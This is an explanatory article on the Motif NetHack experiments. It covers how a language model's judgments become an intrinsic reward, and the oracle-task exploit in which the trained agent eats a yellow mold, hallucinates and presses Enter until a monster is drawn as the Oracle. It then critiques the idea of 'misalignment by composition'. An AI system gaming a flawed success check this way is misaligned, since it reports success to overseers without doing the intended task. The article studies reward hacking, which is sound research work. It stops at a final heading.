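# Reward exploits when a language model's intrinsic reward is added to a task reward

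## How a language model's judgments become a reward and are added to the task reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time, so if the reward measures the wrong thing, the agent learns the wrong behaviour. A reward exploit is behaviour that earns the reward as coded without doing what the designer intended.

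Some agents learn from the sum of two rewards. The task reward, also called the extrinsic reward, comes from the task itself, such as points for winning. The intrinsic reward comes from outside the task and helps the agent learn. Researchers have begun to derive it from large language models, which judge short descriptions of what has just happened in a game. Agents trained on the sum can learn behaviour that the designers of neither reward intended. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) report the best-known case in *Motif*. They trained agents on the dungeon game NetHack, and one that had to find a character called the Oracle learned to hallucinate the Oracle instead of travelling to it.

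### Why add a second reward

At every time step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and then gets a new observation and a reward. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, usually written π, which assigns a probability to each possible action given what the agent has observed. In most games the observation shows only part of the situation, since a closed door hides the room behind it. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

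return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than 0.01 per cent.

A sparse reward is one that the agent hardly ever receives. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, a reward of 1 for solving the task and 0 for everything else. Such a reward is easy to write and defines the goal exactly, but it is very hard to learn from. Until the agent happens to solve the task, every policy it tries earns zero, so the rewards give the training algorithm no way to rank them.

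An intrinsic reward fills the gap with smaller and more frequent payments. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, the agent then trains on

r̄(o) = r(o) + β·r_int(o)

where r is the task reward, r_int the intrinsic reward, o the observation, and β a mixing weight that sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. The agent now optimises r̄, in which the task is only one term.

The source of r_int is hard to choose. A designer can write it by hand, for example as the distance left to the goal, but this takes expert knowledge and must be redone for every new task. A reward for novelty, given whenever the agent sees something unfamiliar, needs no expert, but it works in small environments and fails in those too large to explore exhaustively. A language model offers a way around both difficulties because its training text already contains much of the knowledge a person new to the game would bring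 to it. *Motif*, a summary for general readers from the Quebec research institute Mila, gives the example of a key. A person who picks one up already knows that it may open a door, while an agent that starts from nothing has to discover this by accident.

### NetHack and its tasks

NetHack is a single-player game from 1987 that draws its world in text characters. To win, the player must descend through more than 50 dungeon levels, retrieve the Amulet of Yendor, escape with it and offer it to a god. Every game has newly generated levels, so memorising a route is useless. A successful expert game usually lasts tens of thousands of turns. In 2020, *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues) gave the game a standard interface for reinforcement learning and defined a set of smaller tasks within it.

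Klissarov and colleagues used five tasks. In the score task, the agent maximises the game's own score, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and depth reached. Three staircase tasks give a reward of 50 when the agent enters the second, third and fourth dungeon levels respectively, and no reward before that. The oracle task gives a reward of 50 when the agent finds the Oracle, a character the game places at random at least five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without copying human players.

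The score is a convenient but imprecise measure of progress. Küttler and colleagues recommended it as a proxy, but noted that expert players can finish the game while keeping their score low. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, published in ICLR Blogposts, raises a stronger objection. New monsters appear endlessly on every level, so an agent can stay on the easy levels and earn points by killing them without getting any closer to the amulet, and a perfect score-maximiser would never finish the game.

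NetHack is especially suitable for a language model because, on roughly 10 to 20 per cent of screens, the game prints a line of English about what has just happened, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The model can judge these captions without being able to read the map or operate the controls.

### From game messages to comparisons

In Motif, a language model compares captions, a small network then learns to assign scores that match those comparisons, and finally an agent trains on the scores.

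The captions come from games played by a standard reinforcement-learning agent, which Klissarov and colleagues trained for a billion steps to maximise the score. They saved 100 games after every 100 million steps, which gave them play at many levels of skill, and repeated the run with ten random seeds. The saved games contained about 10 million observations. These recorded what appeared on the screen, but not the actions taken or the rewards received. The researchers then drew 500,000 pairs from these observations.

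The annotator, the language model that judges the captions, was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers instructed it to act as an honest judge of good play. For each pair of messages, they asked it to recall what it knew about NetHack and the aim of the game, analyse both messages, and then name the better one or answer "None". The default prompt also included a hint to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. A simple text search extracted the answer. If the search failed, the researchers asked the model once more, and they dropped the pair if the second search also failed. They counted identical messages, most of which were empty, as ties without querying the model.

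The paper's appendix reproduces a few judgments in full. In one, the annotator had to choose between "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." and "It's solid stone." The output first describes the game's aim correctly. It then links the staircase to the chance of descending deeper and the helm to better odds in combat, describes the solid stone as offering nothing useful, and selects the staircase message.

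Klissarov and colleagues consider this a good example of anticipation, because the annotator credits a staircase for what may come of it later. But the message describes a staircase leading up, and the output repeats the words "a staircase up" before treating it as a way down. The verdict is still sensible, since stairs and a helmet are worth more than a wall, but the reasoning is shaky. Similarly, in another judgment in the appendix, the annotator reasonably declares a tie between an empty message and "It's solid stone.", but mistakes the stone for the floor under the hero's feet. The message appears after the agent has bumped into a wall. A reward built from half a million such verdicts will be broadly right but noisy in particular cases.

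### From comparisons to a number

The agent trains for two billion steps, so asking a 70-billion-parameter model about every step is impractical. According to the notes Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues published with the code for *Motif*, annotating 100,000 pairs takes roughly 72 hours of GPU time, so the full set takes about 360 hours. The second phase therefore replaces the annotator with a small reward model, a network that reads a message character by character and outputs a number, r_φ, where φ stands for the network's adjustable parameters.

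The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring observation o₁ to observation o₂ depends on their scores as follows:

P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = exp(r_φ(o₁)) / [exp(r_φ(o₁)) + exp(r_φ(o₂))]

Two messages with equal scores each win half the time. If one score is higher by 1, that message wins about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 per cent. Training then adjusts φ to make the annotator's recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

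L(φ) = −E[ 1{y=1}·log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + 1{y=2}·log P(o₂ ≻ o₁) + 1{y=∅}·½·(log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + log P(o₂ ≻ o₁)) ]

Here y is the annotator's answer, E is the average over all pairs, and each 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. If the annotator chose o₁, the loss falls as the score of o₁ rises above that of o₂. For a tie (y = ∅), the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal.

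The final scores are mostly what a player would expect. "The door opens.", "You descend the stairs." and "You find a hidden door." rank near the top, along with messages about killing newts, spiders and grid bugs. Messages about kicking one's kitten, collapsing under a heavy load and typing an unknown command rank near the bottom. More surprisingly, "It's a wall." also ranks near the top, and Klissarov and colleagues noticed a general bias towards longer messages.

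The reward model's only input is the message, not the map or the hero's health, so it gives a message the same score whatever the agent did to produce it. The model is not trained further once the agent starts to play.

### From the reward model to the sum

Klissarov and colleagues did not hand these raw scores to the agent. They first put them through a formula:

r_int(message) = 1{r_φ(message) ≥ ε} · r_φ(message) / N(message)^β

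The β here is an exponent and has nothing to do with the mixing weight that Zheng and colleagues denote by the same letter.

Before the formula is applied, r_φ is normalised by subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. A step like this is necessary because the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. After normalisation, an average message scores 0 and an unusually good one might score 2.

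The term with ε is a threshold. Klissarov and colleagues set ε at the median of the scores, so any message in the lower half earns zero reward. They did this to suppress noise from an imperfect annotator, and they acknowledge that it also discards meaning. After thresholding, the agent receives no penalty for even the worst messages in the game, such as the one for kicking the kitten, which ranks near the very bottom of the reward model's list.

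The denominator reduces the reward for repeated messages. N is the episodic count, the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and β is 3. If N includes the current occurrence, as it must to avoid dividing by zero the first time, the agent receives the full reward for a message's first appearance, an eighth for its second, a twenty-seventh for its third and a thousandth for its tenth. The series 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … sums to about 1.2, so an agent that triggered the same message forever would earn only about a fifth more than by triggering it once, and it has to trigger new messages to earn more. Without the count (β = 0), the method failed on the score task. The annotator favours handling armour and weapons, which the task's controls do not allow, and the agent got stuck in endless loops of attempting it.

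In the third phase an agent learns to play using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that improves the policy in small, limited steps. Its reward at each step is

r_effective = α₁·r_int + α₂·r

with one mixing weight for each reward. Klissarov and colleagues list the values for every task in their code release:

| Task | What earns the task reward | Task weight α₂ | Intrinsic weight α₁ |
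|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Increases in the game score | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Staircase (levels 2, 3 and 4) | 50 on entering the level | 10 | 0.1 |
| Oracle | 50 on finding the Oracle | 10 | 0.1 |

They say the larger task weight gives the agent an incentive to reach the goal. With these settings, finding the Oracle adds 10 × 50 = 500 to the total reward, while a very good message with a normalised score of 2 adds 0.2 the first time it appears. But the agent can collect the small rewards from its first moves, and it gets the large one only if it finds the Oracle.

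### What the intrinsic reward achieves alone

With α₂ set to zero, the agent trains only on the intrinsic reward distilled from the annotator's judgments. On the score task, this agent reached a higher game score, averaged over ten training runs, than an agent trained on the score itself. Adding the two rewards raised the score further. Klissarov and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which deep reinforcement learning on an intrinsic reward alone had beaten training on the environment's reward in a complex task where that reward is fairly frequent. Random Network Distillation, an established novelty reward and their main comparison, brought hardly any benefit.

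The two agents also played differently. The agent trained on the score rushed downwards because each new level brings points and more gold, and it met monsters too strong for it. The agent trained only on the intrinsic reward killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and survived longer, which is closer to how people play. An agent trained on both rewards used its better fighting skills to go deeper, and gave up some survival time for more gold and a higher score.

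A pet accompanies the hero from the start of the game and helps in fights. The agent trained on the task reward killed it in 99.4 per cent of games. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the agent could have scored from. With the intrinsic reward, the figure was 33.4 per cent, but it varied widely (±25.14 percentage points, against ±0.63 for the other agent), so it gives only a rough idea of what a single training run would produce. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that the intrinsic reward captures people's ordinary reluctance to kill a companion. The threshold suggests a more modest explanation. Messages about hurting the pet earn zero rather than a penalty, so the agent may spare its pet mainly because it no longer has the strong incentive to kill it that the score provided.

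The annotator's preferences also depend on its instructions. When the researchers changed the prompt to favour agents that engage in combat, the agent trained on the new reward killed 150 per cent more monsters than one trained with no hint in the prompt, but the reward also began to encourage attacks on the pet. With a prompt about gold, the agent collected 106 per cent more gold.

The intrinsic-only agent never received the score as a reward, but the score still influenced its training indirectly. The default prompt told the annotator to favour score-maximising play, and the captions came from agents that had trained on the score. When the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt, the reward still worked well, though less well than with it. The captions are a bigger problem. Zheng and colleagues object that collecting a varied set of them often takes an agent that already has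 a workable reward, and the lack of such a reward is the problem that intrinsic rewards are supposed to solve. The score is also a loose measure of progress, because an agent that stays alive and keeps killing monsters will score well even if it gets nowhere in the dungeon.

The annotator still contributes to Motif's performance. Klissarov and colleagues tried a version without a language model, which gave every message the same value of 1, and it performed clearly worse than Motif.

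The benefit of such a reward is clearer on the sparse tasks. On the tasks that give a reward only at the third or fourth dungeon level, neither the agent trained on the task reward alone nor the one with the added novelty reward ever succeeded. The agent trained only on the language model's reward made real progress on both, because it earned small rewards for finding the doors, hidden passages and stairs on the way down. Adding the task reward improved its results further. The advantage was smaller on the easiest staircase task, where Motif learned faster but the novelty reward led to a better final success rate.

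These results date from 2023 and relied on a language model from that year as the annotator. On the task that rewards reaching the third level, agents succeeded more often with judgments from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than with those from its 13- or 7-billion-parameter versions. The general approach has since become easier to apply. Zheng and colleagues built a system called ONI that collects the judgments while the agent is training, so it doesn't need a ready-made set of captions. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, labelled some 810,000 captions over two billion steps of play, often no more than 0.04 per cent of what the agent observed. ONI matched Motif on a range of sparse-reward NetHack tasks, and its agents also train on a weighted sum of the intrinsic reward and the task reward.

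## The NetHack oracle exploit step by step

An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards completed the oracle task in about 30 per cent of games. Klissarov and colleagues found that it almost never went past the first dungeon level, where the Oracle never appears. The agent had learned to make the screen show the Oracle next to it, and the code that assigns the reward uses the screen to detect the Oracle.

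### How the task decides that the agent has found the Oracle

The Oracle is a character who sells advice. Killing her normally ends consultations for the rest of the game, and a player who angers her must pacify her before buying more, according to NetHackWiki's *Oracle (monster)*. She lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels. To reach her, a player must find several staircases, often by searching whole levels, and survive the monsters on the way.

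The task requires the agent only to stand near the Oracle, not to buy anything from her. *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a forum post by D'Oro, one of Motif's two lead authors, explains that the task counts as solved if the Oracle's symbol is in a map cell near the agent's own symbol. The condition can't include the dungeon level, since the agent satisfied it on the first level.

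NetHack prints the Oracle as @, the same character it uses for shopkeepers and many other figures. A reader of the post asked whether any @ would do, which would cover some 80 kinds of monster, and suggested that the easiest solution would then be to stand beside a shopkeeper on the second or third level. One of the lead authors replied that the condition checks for the Oracle specifically. This is possible because the game stores a number, called a glyph, for every printed character that identifies exactly what the cell shows. The learning environment passes the map to the agent as a 21 by 79 grid of glyphs.

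The test can fail because a glyph records what the game displays. Normally the display matches the monster in the cell, and the test works as intended. When the hero hallucinates, NetHack draws each monster as a different, randomly chosen one and keeps changing the choice, so a newt drawn as the Oracle also satisfies the condition.

### What the agent learned to do

Klissarov and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with one game, and D'Oro adds some detail. The agent proceeds as follows:

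1. It stays on the first level, running in circles, and survives for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, a monster printed as F. NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monster, so the wait can be long.
2. It kills the mold.
3. It eats the corpse straight away. The corpse contains a hallucinogen, and the word "Hallu" appears in the status line at the bottom of the screen.
4. It stays close to another monster without attacking, even if the monster attacks first.
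5. The monster's appearance keeps changing. In the illustrated game it looks like a Yeti for a while and later like the Oracle. At that moment the condition holds, and the environment pays the task reward.

D'Oro calls this wireheading, which means interfering with the signal behind a reward instead of achieving what the signal should measure. Here, the agent changes the hero's perceptions that the reward depends on, without modifying the reward code.

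In the discussion under the post, someone asked whether the language model had proposed the trick. Another reader, who had talked to the author, replied that the agent had found it through reinforcement learning. Motif's design supports this answer, since the language model had made all its judgments before the agent began to play.

But those judgments did lead to rewards for parts of the route. Messages about kills earn a high intrinsic reward, and so does the question "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?", which the game asks when the hero tries to eat something on the floor. The same question about a yellow mold would probably also score high, since most of the letters are the same. An agent that collects these rewards will kill what it meets and try to eat the remains, which will eventually make it hallucinate.

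The fourth step is harder to explain this way. Messages about hitting monsters also score highly, so the intrinsic reward encourages fighting. The agent most likely holds back because finding the Oracle earns 500 points, far more than a fight could.

The discount factor determines how much of the long wait the task reward can explain. At γ = 0.99, a reward 2,000 steps away counts for about two billionths of its value, so the 500 points give the agent practically no reason to stay alive until a mold appears. At γ = 0.999, they would still count for about 14 per cent. D'Oro reports that the agent can't learn the necessary skills from the task reward alone, which suggests that the intrinsic reward motivates it through the first stage.

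Hallucination also occurred in the games that supplied the captions. One of the lowest-scoring messages is "Everything looks SO boring now.", which NetHack prints when hallucination wears off. The agents in those games were trained on the game score, so they had no reason to wait beside a monster while hallucinating.

In the standard environment, the agent has a command for eating but can't use it on most of the items it carries, so Klissarov and colleagues also added an action that eats a random item from its pack. They don't say whether the exploit needed this change. It may not have, because the new action applies to carried items and a dead mold's corpse lies on the floor.

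### The odds of seeing the Oracle

A NetHack player with the username quiet_NaN read D'Oro's post and objected that the agent was very unlikely to see the Oracle in this way. The game has about 385 types of monster. If a hallucinated monster is equally likely to look like any of them, each redraw shows the Oracle with a probability of 1 in 385. The chance of seeing her at least once in n redraws is

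P(n) = 1 − (384/385)ⁿ

Ten redraws give a 2.6 per cent chance. The agent needs about 137 redraws for a 30 per cent chance and about 267 for a 50 per cent chance. If the picture changes once per turn, even a 30 per cent chance requires the agent to spend about 137 turns next to a monster without fighting back. The commenter judged that a beginning character wouldn't survive this unless the monster was its own pet. But pets move away and are faster than the hero, so the agent would spend much of the roughly 200-turn hallucination chasing its pet.

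The agent would actually need more than 137 redraws, because its 30 per cent success rate covers all games, including those in which it never finds a mold or dies before it can eat one. If the agent hallucinated in half of the games, it would have to succeed in 60 per cent of those, which takes about 352 redraws beside a single monster. The hallucination from one corpse would end long before that.

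The lead author who replied accepted the arithmetic and agreed that the agent couldn't survive that many turns beside a monster without attacking. But the objection had prompted a closer look at the agent's behaviour, which showed that it was pressing the Enter key. This changes the hallucinated pictures without any game time passing, so the monster never gets a turn to attack and the agent can keep pressing Enter until the Oracle appears.

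Klissarov and colleagues leave the Enter key's role out of the paper. They write that the agent must avoid aggression and "hope to survive the encounter", which suggests that the last stage depends on how long the agent can survive. With the Enter key, the agent needs to survive only until a monster is next to it. Pressing the key takes no game time, so the hallucination can't wear off while the agent is pressing it. This explanation comes from a forum comment, with no counts or recording to support it, but it fits the 30 per cent success rate far better than the published account does.

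It also moves the difficulty to the earlier stages. An agent that can redraw the screen several hundred times without using a game turn will nearly always see the Oracle eventually, so most failures probably happen before that point. In some games, a yellow mold may never appear in time. In others, the agent may starve, since, as quiet_NaN also remarked, the occasional goblin or lichen corpse isn't enough food for a long stay on the first level.

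The environment only weakly discourages commands that take no game time. As first described, its tasks subtract 0.001 from the reward for each such command. With a 1 in 385 chance per press, the agent needs 385 presses on average, for a total penalty of 0.385, or 3.85 after multiplication by the task weight, compared with a reward of 500 for success.

Discounting reduces the agent's reward more, because every press counts as a training step even though no time passes in the game. At γ = 0.99, a 500-point reward 137 presses away is worth about 126 points, which is still ample reason to keep pressing.

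The same odds help explain how the agent could find the exploit by accident. An agent that often eats corpses and presses keys almost at random will sometimes redraw the screen while hallucinating next to a monster. Over two billion training steps, a 1 in 385 chance per redraw is easily high enough for the agent to find the exploit. To reach the real Oracle by accident, it would have to descend at least four staircases, and it would get no task reward until it reached the Oracle.

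### The other runs on the oracle task

Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on the task in several other ways. They report some of the results only as curves in the paper's figures.

| Rewards | Annotator and prompt | Success check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | None | Original | Never succeeds |
| Intrinsic reward only | 70B, default | Original | Never succeeds |
| Task reward plus a novelty reward | None | Original | No meaningful progress |
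| Task reward plus the same value for every message | None | Original | No meaningful progress |
| Sum | 70B, default | Original | About 30 per cent, by hallucinating |
| Sum | 70B, reworded | Original | Goes down to the Oracle (curve only) |
| Sum | 7B or 13B | Original | Much less consistent than with 70B (curve only) |
| Sum | 70B, default | No success while hallucinating | Succeeds less often than with the original check (curve only) |
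| Intrinsic reward only | 70B, default | No success while hallucinating | Slightly better than the comparison methods (curve only) |

The three novelty rewards, Random Network Distillation, E3B and NovelD, failed even after the researchers tuned each one, trying intrinsic weights from 0.001 or lower up to 10 while keeping the task weight at 10. The version without a language model is more informative, because it kept Motif's preference for new messages and still failed. The agent apparently needed some guidance towards useful events before it could reach the task reward, whether by playing as intended or by using an exploit.

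#### The reworded prompt

Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt for the annotator that meant nearly the same as the first. Both take the model through the same steps and include the same hint about the score. The default prompt has the model analyze "gameplay descriptions" using the texts themselves and "your knowledge of NetHack". The reworded prompt has it explain the "meaning and obvious effect" of each of the "gameplay messages". It also includes the instruction "Comment on uncertainty" and has the model pick the message most likely to show improvement.

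The agent made its character hallucinate when the default prompt was used, but with the reworded prompt it learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle, as the task's designers had intended. The environment, success check and annotator were the same in both cases.

The paper attributes the difference to the prompt's wording, which changes the annotator's preferences and therefore the intrinsic reward and what the agent learns. It doesn't identify the messages responsible. One candidate is the question about eating a corpse, which has no "obvious effect" until the player answers it. The reworded prompt might have lowered that message's score and so given the agent less practice at eating. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check because Klissarov and colleagues released the annotations for both prompts with their code.

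On the score task, the rewording made no significant difference. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to the many ways an agent can score well, whereas the oracle task defines success very narrowly. Because success on the oracle task is all or nothing, the agent is likely to keep favoring whichever route first earns it the 500 points, and a small change in the intrinsic reward could determine which route it finds first. D'Oro concludes that engineers may hardly be able to predict whether such a system will behave as intended.

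Part of the difference could be chance. An agent has to stumble on the exploit before it can learn it, so repeating the same training run might give a different result. Klissarov and colleagues averaged their main results, including the 30 per cent figure, over ten training runs with different random seeds, and used five for their experiments on steering the agent with prompts. They don't say how many runs they used for the rewording experiment, or how many of the ten runs with the default prompt ended in hallucination. If all ten did, and the agent went downstairs in every run with the reworded prompt, the wording is almost certainly the cause. The evidence would be much weaker if the outcome varied between runs with the same prompt.

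#### The version that requires a sober agent

To test whether Motif could also solve the task as intended, the researchers added a condition to the success check. In this version, called oracle-sober, the agent must stand by the Oracle without hallucinating. The two rewards and the task weight of 10 stayed the same.

With the shortcut closed, the agent still succeeded, though less often than before, and Klissarov and colleagues call its performance satisfying. The agent could therefore learn the real task, but training had led it to the exploit, which succeeded more often. The researchers expect that mentioning the task in the prompt would improve the result considerably, because the dungeon splits into two branches on the way down and the Oracle is in only one.

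Their result for the agent trained on the intrinsic reward alone is slightly puzzling. It did a little better than the comparison methods on oracle-sober, but D'Oro reports that it never found the Oracle on the original task. Any success under the stricter check also counts under the looser one, and the agent's training doesn't depend on the task reward, so it should do at least as well on the original task. Most likely, it reached the Oracle very rarely and D'Oro's "never" is a rounded figure.

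#### Larger and smaller annotators

The size of the annotator mattered, as it did on the staircase task. The agent found the Oracle much more consistently with judgments from the largest Llama 2 than with judgments from the two smaller versions. Klissarov and colleagues present this as evidence that good performance on the task emerges with the largest model.

But this experiment used the original success check, which doesn't distinguish a hallucinated Oracle from a real one. With the largest annotator and the default prompt, the agent usually succeeded by hallucinating, so the higher curve probably shows that better judgments helped the agent exploit the check more reliably. The paper does not describe how the agents with the smaller annotators behaved when they succeeded.

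The same problem affects any comparison on the original task that reports only success rates. The released code includes a data file of average returns at each stage of training for several seeds, so anyone can look up the numbers for the main comparisons instead of reading them off the curves. With a reward of 50 for success, an average return of 15 corresponds to a success rate of about 30 per cent, but it doesn't show whether the agent succeeded by travelling or by hallucinating.

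### Later work on the task

Zheng and colleagues reused the oracle task to test ONI. They note that earlier work had found unexpected ways to solve it through reward hacking, but they kept it because it is still a difficult sparse-reward problem.

They first reran Motif from its published code with two newer annotators, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They found no significant difference between the two on the oracle and score tasks, so they used the smaller model afterwards. This is consistent with the earlier result for Llama 2, because a small model from 2024 may know enough about NetHack to do what previously required the largest Llama 2 model. But the oracle task gives the same reward for both routes, so the comparison can't show whether the two annotators led to the same behaviour.

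ONI has three versions. The simplest stores the language model's labels for individual messages, helpful or unhelpful, and looks them up when a message appears again. The second trains a classifier on these labels, so that it can also label messages the language model hasn't. The third uses the language model to compare pairs of messages, as Motif does. Over five training runs, the version with the classifier matched Motif on every task except the oracle task, where it still performed well. An agent trained on the task reward alone failed completely on the oracle task, as it had in the original experiments. When Zheng and colleagues ran the language model on four graphics processors instead of one, it labelled many more messages, but the results on the oracle and score tasks hardly changed.

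They also tested a much cruder reward, which measures how closely a message's wording resembles that of a written goal and is smaller for repeated messages. It came close to Motif and ONI across the tasks, even though no language model judged the messages during training. It failed completely without the reduction for repeats. A version of Motif that valued all messages equally had also failed. Together, these results suggest that an agent needs some preference among messages to make progress on such tasks, but that the preference can be fairly rough.

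It is unclear whether ONI's agents found the real Oracle, because the main results are success rates that count a hallucinated Oracle as a success. The agents could drink potions and cast spells as well as eat, and some NetHack potions cause hallucination, so they may have had more ways to trigger the exploit than the original agent. Motif's code already included the sober version of the task, which would have prevented the exploit. Zheng and colleagues measured how deep their agents went into the dungeon, but they report this only for agents trained without the task reward. The same measurement for the oracle runs would show whether those agents went deep enough to reach the Oracle.

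## Misalignment by composition: what the term claims and whether the case fits it

Klissarov and colleagues treat the hallucinating agent as an instance of a more general problem, which they call misalignment by composition. They define it as misaligned behaviour that emerges when an agent optimises a combination of rewards, even though optimising each reward alone leads to aligned behaviour. Aligned behaviour here means what the designer intended or would approve of. They suspect that the problem may also occur in other systems, such as chat agents.

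Whether the term fits affects where engineers should look for the fault. If adding two sound rewards can itself produce bad behaviour, testing each reward separately isn't enough. But if one reward was already faulty, engineers should find and repair that fault.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent trained on the task reward alone behaves in an aligned way.
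2. An agent trained on the intrinsic reward alone behaves in an aligned way.
3. An agent trained on the sum of the two misbehaves, by hallucinating the Oracle.
4. Therefore, combining the rewards causes the misbehaviour.

Premise 1 is the weakest. The agent trained on the task reward alone never found the Oracle, real or hallucinated, and learned nothing. One of Motif's lead authors calls this behaviour incompetent but still counts it as aligned. An agent that has never earned the reward has had no chance to show how it would earn it. It doesn't exploit the faulty check or travel to the Oracle because it can't do either.

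Incompetence can easily look like good behaviour in such tests. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in small grid worlds, one of which measures whether an agent resists interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum for safety, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked into the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it must have picked the item up. Its score is therefore not evidence that it would accept an interruption it understood.

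From the start, any agent that hallucinated would also have received the task reward, however it had learned to play. A fair test of premise 1 needs a skilled agent. For example, researchers could let an agent learn NetHack from human games and then train it on the oracle reward alone. If it hallucinated, premise 1 would be false.

The introduction to the *Motif* paper has a more careful version of the claim. It describes only the intrinsic reward as aligned, and calls the resulting agent misaligned with respect to the task reward. Here "the task reward" can only mean the task as its designers intended it, since the agent earns the reward as coded. This version avoids premise 1, but it is less surprising because it allows that the task reward was faulty to begin with.

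Premise 2 holds loosely, since the agent trained only on the intrinsic reward played much as people do. But "aligned" here means playing sensibly in general, while for the task reward it meant looking for the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues don't report how often the intrinsic-only agent ate yellow molds and hallucinated. If it did so regularly, most of the exploit came from the intrinsic reward, and combining the rewards added only the habit of waiting beside a monster.

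Premise 3 is true of the default prompt. With the reworded prompt, an agent trained on a sum of the same form went down the dungeon as intended, so adding the two rewards doesn't always produce the exploit.

The conclusion is therefore true only in the weak sense that combining the rewards was one of several necessary conditions for the exploit. The agent learned to survive and eat from the intrinsic reward and received the task reward for the result. The exploit also required the fault in the success check, and it depended on the wording of the prompt.

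Klissarov and colleagues' reply to the objection about premise 1 is that the intrinsic reward gave the agent new capabilities, which it could then use to exploit the environment's reward. One lead author adds that people naively expect two rewards that each give good results alone to give a good result together, and that this fails if one of them makes the agent more capable.

The reply is plausible, and the practical warning still holds. Testing each reward alone would not have revealed the faulty check, because the agent would have failed with the task reward and played sensibly with the intrinsic reward. But under this explanation, the exploit came from the agent's skill, so anything else that made the agent equally skilled, such as human demonstrations or a better exploration method, might have led to the same exploit without a second reward.

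### Two ways for a sum to go wrong

The definition refers to rewards that "lead to" aligned behaviour. This could mean that the best possible policy for each reward is a good one, or that training on each reward happens to produce a good one. Each reading fits a different failure.

#### A shifted optimum

In a shifted optimum, the best policy for the sum is bad although the best policy for each reward is good. Suppose a news site trains a program to choose stories, with one reward for the minutes people spend reading and another for the number of times they share a story. The program can follow one of three policies:

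| Policy | Reading reward | Sharing reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, careful reports | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Short jokes | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Invented scandals | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Training on reading time alone leads to careful reports, and training on shares alone leads to jokes, both of which are harmless. Training on the sum of the two rewards leads to invented scandals, which are harmful. Testing each reward separately would not have revealed this.

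The arithmetic carries over to reinforcement learning because expected return is linear in the reward. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, then

J_sum(π) = α₁·J_int(π) + α₂·J_task(π)

so a policy's value under the sum is always the weighted sum of its two separate values. The result also doesn't depend on equal weights. If the reading reward has weight w and the sharing reward has weight 1 − w, the three policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 8. The scandals win for any w between 0.2 and 0.8, that is, unless one reward counts more than four times as much as the other. Alternating between reports and jokes doesn't help, since an even mixture scores only 5 on each reward.

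In this example, both rewards were already wrong about the scandals. Each gives them 8 points but gives one of the harmless policies 0. The mistake does no damage when the program trains on either reward alone, because another policy scores 10. When the rewards are added, the scandals score 16 and rank first.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a related failure exactly. An agent moves between three states. The reward is 0 in the first state, −1 in the second, and a large number M in the third. The agent has to pass through the second state to reach the third, and each attempt to leave the first state succeeds only with a small probability ε. The best policy is to keep moving, which gives an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, or about 9.8 when ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000.

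Suppose a designer adds a bonus for the second state because it leads to the third. Once the second state's total reward exceeds εM/(1 + ε), or about 9.9 with these numbers, the best policy is to stay there forever. A bonus of 11, only about one per cent of the goal's value, is enough. The agent's true average reward then falls from 9.8 to −1.

Motif also gives intrinsic reward for means to an end, such as opened doors and dead monsters, so the danger is relevant to it. But the three-state case doesn't strictly meet the definition of misalignment by composition. An agent trained on the bonus alone would also stay in the second state forever, so testing the bonus separately would reveal the problem.

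#### An unlocked exploit

In an unlocked exploit, the bad behaviour would increase the task reward from the beginning, but an agent trained on that reward alone never learns to do it. With the added reward, the agent learns the skills it lacks and finds the exploit, which the task reward then reinforces.

This is the more familiar situation. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), most earlier work on agents that interfere with their rewards studies whether agents will find an exploit that is already the best policy for the reward. The paper also cites experiments in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour. In this situation, the intrinsic reward in Motif is just one way of making an agent more capable.

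Hallucinating is less certain to be the best policy for the oracle task, because a perfect player might reach the real Oracle in nearly every game, while a yellow mold may never appear. The argument requires only the weaker claim that the task reward is as high for a hallucinated Oracle as for a real one.

The two failures also need different fixes. Correcting the task reward removes an unlocked exploit. With a shifted optimum, each reward seems fine by itself, so the designer has to change the weights, combine the rewards differently, or find the flaw they share.

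### Which failure the oracle results point to

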